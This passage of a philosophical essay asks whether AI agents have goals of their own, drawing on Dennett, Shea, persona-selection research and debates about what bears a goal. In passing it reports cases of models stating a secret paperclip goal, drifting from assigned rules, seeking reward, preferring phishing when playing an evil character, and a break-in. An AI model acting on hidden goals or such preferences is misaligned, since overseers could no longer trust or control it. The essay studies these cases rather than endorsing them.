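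Courts can often decide who is responsible for an agent's conduct without settling whether its goals are its own. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose attributing that conduct to identifiable people or companies, under rules such as those that make employers liable for what their staff do at work. An employer can be liable for a delivery driver's accident even though the driver has goals of his own.

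### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. Physics is enough to predict how a stone will fall. For an alarm clock, it is easier to rely on its design and expect it to ring at the set time. For a chess computer, the best method is to treat it as a rational player that wants to win and work out which move such a player would choose. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system has goals if people can predict its behavior reliably and efficiently by treating it as having them.

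Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain his test in terms of compression. A pattern in data is real if it allows a more efficient description than a complete record. Suppose an agent makes 100 moves on a 7 by 7 grid over several runs towards the same square. Each move is up, down, left or right, so a complete record takes 2 bits per move, or 200 bits. Someone with the map can instead write down the goal, one of 49 squares, in 6 bits. Suppose also that each step has exactly one best move and the agent makes it 97 times. Each of the three exceptions takes another 9 bits, 7 for the step and 2 for the direction, so the whole description takes 6 + 27 = 33 bits.

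If the agent made the best move only two-thirds of the time, the description would take about 150 bits even with the most efficient code. By this measure, having a goal is a matter of degree.

Critics object that the test is too generous. Someone can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-desires" to language models, a term that leaves open whether these are real desires. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that even ELIZA would have quasi-desires. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions.

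Dennett's test can exclude ELIZA, though, because its short rules are a better guide to its replies than any desires we might attribute to it. But nobody can predict a coding agent's next edit by reading its billions of weights. Keeling and Street make a similar point about Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Physics explains everything the ball does, and two castaways guessing at its moods would have no reason to agree. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making the request.

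But a prediction can succeed even when the supposed goal isn't guiding the behaviour. Agents often carried on after researchers had blanked out their task, and an observer who assumed they still had the old goal would have predicted many of their steps correctly. Philosophers who are realists about goals therefore also require an internal state that represents the goal and steers behaviour. The signal for the next job in the coding study comes close to being such a state. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations of the world, but find the evidence about their dispositions to act inconclusive.

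A list of internal goals may not be enough either. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent also has to trade off its goals in a fairly stable way. Someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep their friends' respect will achieve neither if they switch priorities every minute. Behavioural tests like Dennett's already include this requirement, since an incoherent agent is hard to predict, but realists have to add it. GPT-5 mini did badly by this standard when it drifted away from the rule to skip security checks.

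### Shea's argument about purposes

An agent might pass all these tests and still pursue only other people's goals. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that this is the situation of current AI agents. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers.
2. A purpose can be a system's own, or something outside the system can impose it.
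3. In nature, a system's own purposes arise in "synergy" with its goal-directed behaviour.
4. Current AI agents lack this synergy, even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want.

So AI agents act for imposed purposes, while organisms have purposes of their own.

The answer depends largely on what "synergy" means. One natural reading is that the behaviour and the system keep each other going. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar keeps it alive to swim towards more. This fits Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, where an outcome counts as a system's function partly because producing it in the past helped to sustain the behaviour, through natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival. Passing a test doesn't sustain a coding agent in this way, because the run ends and the developer decides whether to start another.

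Training may provide what is missing, because attempts that succeed make similar behaviour more common, and learning is also on the 2018 list. However, a dog that learns to fetch for biscuits gets food, even though the trainer chose the trick. In reinforcement learning, the developers choose what earns a high score, but the score does nothing to keep the model running. The fourth premise is therefore defensible, but only if a system's own purposes require a benefit to the system and not just a history of reinforcement.

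Shea's argument differs from the older idea that artefacts can't have purposes of their own because people made them. *Machine Intentions* describes the sceptic's intuition that a robot can't act of its own accord because its design completely determines its purpose. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, similarly treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside. Shea doesn't think that having purposes of one's own requires biology. On the reading above, a bacterium that chemists had assembled from scratch would have its own purposes as soon as it began to feed itself.

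AI systems could therefore acquire such purposes, and Shea sees "tiny hints" of this already. Two cases weakly fit this account. On the simulated island, techniques that worked went into the agents' notes and shaped their behavior in later sessions. Companies also run more copies of models that users like, so a model's success affects how widely it operates. A designed need, such as a target level of competence, would count for little unless missing the target threatened the agent's continued operation. Shea concludes that developers can choose to build more powerful tools without giving them purposes of their own.

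### Does the argument fit human goals?

Every human goal has causes outside the person, so a goal doesn't belong to someone else just because it came from outside. For example, a taste for sugar spread because it helped our ancestors survive. A developer has plans for an agent, while evolution had none for us, but that difference may not matter much. If we discovered that aliens had designed human hunger for some project of theirs, eating would still keep us alive, and it would be odd to conclude that we had only ever eaten on their behalf.

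Some biologists think an animal's independence lies in its immediate choices. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) gives the example of a hare whose genes may make it generally cautious but don't determine whether it hides or runs. On one view the article describes, agency is this ability to set short-term goals and act on them. A coding agent that decides to read two more files before editing does something similar, so this criterion doesn't distinguish it from the hare.

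Upbringing is a harder case for Shea's argument. Suppose a girl practises the violin because her parents insist, and at thirty she still plays every evening, long after they have stopped caring. Playing doesn't keep her alive, but few people would deny that the goal is now hers. One reason, suggested by Harry Frankfurt's work, is that on reflection she wants to be someone who plays. A model can also write that it endorses its goals, and training shaped that answer much as upbringing shaped the violinist's reflections. Her behaviour is better evidence that the goal is hers, because she keeps playing even when it means less sleep and less time with friends.

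Shea could answer that the violinist already has purposes of her own, and that later goals can become hers by connecting to them. For example, an accountant closes the books every month because her employer wants it done, but she accepts that goal because it serves her own goal of earning a salary. She would drop her employer's goal if the pay stopped.

An AI agent usually has nothing comparable underlying its goals. The date repair served the developer, and the agent would have had no reason to make it without the request. A reward-seeking model is a partial exception because it treats the task as a means to a high score, but its developers chose what scores well. Models' preferences are another possible exception. If agents really did try harder to send money to recipients they favoured, a user's goal could match or conflict with what they preferred.

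### A character learned from human text

To say whether the goals belong to the agent, we need to know what the agent is. Some researchers think the goals belong to a character that the model enacts.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out an early version of this view. It mainly discusses models that have only been pretrained. If such a model reads the start of a dialogue with a helpful assistant, it continues with what a helpful assistant would probably write. The model can also play other parts, because its training text is full of novels, screenplays and interviews.

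Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model's role-play to a game of 20 questions. A person playing fairly picks an object and sticks with it, while a model only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, the model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation continues. The characters can appear to have goals, but they hold that the model playing them has none. They add that the difference between role-playing an agent that acts for itself and being one matters less once the system can take actions such as sending emails.

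*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Post-training makes this character much more stable. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, so its traits predict much of what the system does.

One of their examples shows how such a character can acquire a goal. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic had no reason to train Claude to want paperclips. The model seems to have produced this goal because it fit the character, since an AI obsessed with making paperclips is familiar from writing about dangerous machines.

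It is less clear whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals itself. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. If developers trained a system to keep users engaged, for example, it might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

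To look for goals outside the character, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete text in the user's turn. The user said they would give the model a dice problem if a coin landed heads and ask it to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The text stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model behind it gave both outcomes about equal probability.

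Post-training therefore created a preference that also affects text outside the Assistant's turns. Training may have put this preference directly into the weights, or the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model finds dull, would show whether the effect goes beyond avoiding harm. Other evidence counts against a hidden agenda. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats, without the usual chat format, it continued as if the request were part of a data file and wrote several lines of code.

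Keeling and Street give the character an even larger role, arguing that it is the best candidate for a mind in a chatbot. They contrast it with a ruthless queen played by Roberta in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Attributing desires to the queen predicts the game well, but understanding Roberta works at least as well and also predicts what happens when she drops the act. Dennett's test therefore favours attributing a mind only to Roberta. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no such player behind it. The coin test makes their conclusion less certain, because it found a preference outside the character's lines.

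### What would bear the goal?

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for what has a language model's mental states, if it has any. The weights, an obvious candidate, stay fixed during a conversation and can produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular computer is a poor candidate because it may serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between data centres. Chalmers therefore favours the thread of a conversation, whatever hardware or model continues it. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* cites his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is one cart to the customer even though many machines maintain it.

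Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models partway through a text breaks continuity. While a model writes, each new token can draw on internal results from all the earlier ones. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it" and chose the word "rabbit" before starting the line. If another model took over after two words, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

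This matters less for many of the goals agents pursue, because they are written in the text. A new model that took over the billing job would still read the request and the failed test. It could continue the job, though without any plan the first model had formed but not written down.

Some preferences depend on the character the model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that found an internal signal of how much a model likes a task. When the model played the ordinary Assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it played an evil character, the signal became strong for phishing. Similarly, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that shifting the activations of Llama 3.3 70B away from the Assistant could make it deny being a language model.

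If an agent has a harness, its goals could belong to a larger system. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes a language model agent as typically consisting of a prompt that states what it is, further context and perhaps memories from a database. In the Bun project, the error lists and loops preserved the goal, so the goal may have belonged to the whole system, and it would then be hard to exclude Sumner from that system.

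The candidates lead to different expectations about what a goal should survive.

| Bearer of the goal | The goal should survive | The goal should change or disappear with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New prompts, characters and harnesses | Further training or a different model |
| Character | New conversations in which the model plays the same character | A different character |
| One conversation | A move to another computer | A fresh conversation |
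| Whole system with its memory | Replacing the model with one of similar ability | Loss of the memory or instructions that store the goal |

Different goals may therefore belong to different things. The island agents' preference for varied activity probably belongs to the weights or to the trained Assistant, since changing the model affected it more than removing the persona file did. The liking for phishing belonged to a character, and the plan to translate Bun belonged to the larger system.

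### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

Researchers could test one goal against the whole table, such as an agent's tendency to finish a job instead of handing it back half done. They could run the agent in several harnesses, with and without an instruction to persist, and as characters ranging from diligent to lazy. If only a change of model removed the tendency, the weights would be its most likely source. If the agent gave up at once when playing the lazy character, the tendency would belong to its usual character.

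*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes experimental interventions to tell apart the appearance of a goal and a mechanism that stores and stabilises it. For example, an experimenter could delete the goal from an agent's memory file and see whether the agent restores it from its other notes.

We can't decide what "own" should mean by running such an experiment. A goal might be an agent's own because it is stored inside the agent, because nobody else chose it, because the agent endorses it, or because pursuing it sustains the agent. The violinist's goal is her own in the sense that it is stored inside her and she endorses it, but not in the sense that nobody else chose it, since her parents did.

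The word "want" causes similar trouble. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* discusses the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who puts the chance that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Gowers uses the word only for outward behaviour that we can reasonably see as fulfilling aims that came from training. His evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in. Shea could accept all that evidence and still hold that the agents were acting for purposes imposed on them.

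If an agent had to earn the money for its own computing, in a line of work its developers had chosen, its goal would still have come from other people. But its success would keep it running, as sugar keeps the bacterium alive, and on that reading of Shea's argument it would have begun to act for a purpose of its own.
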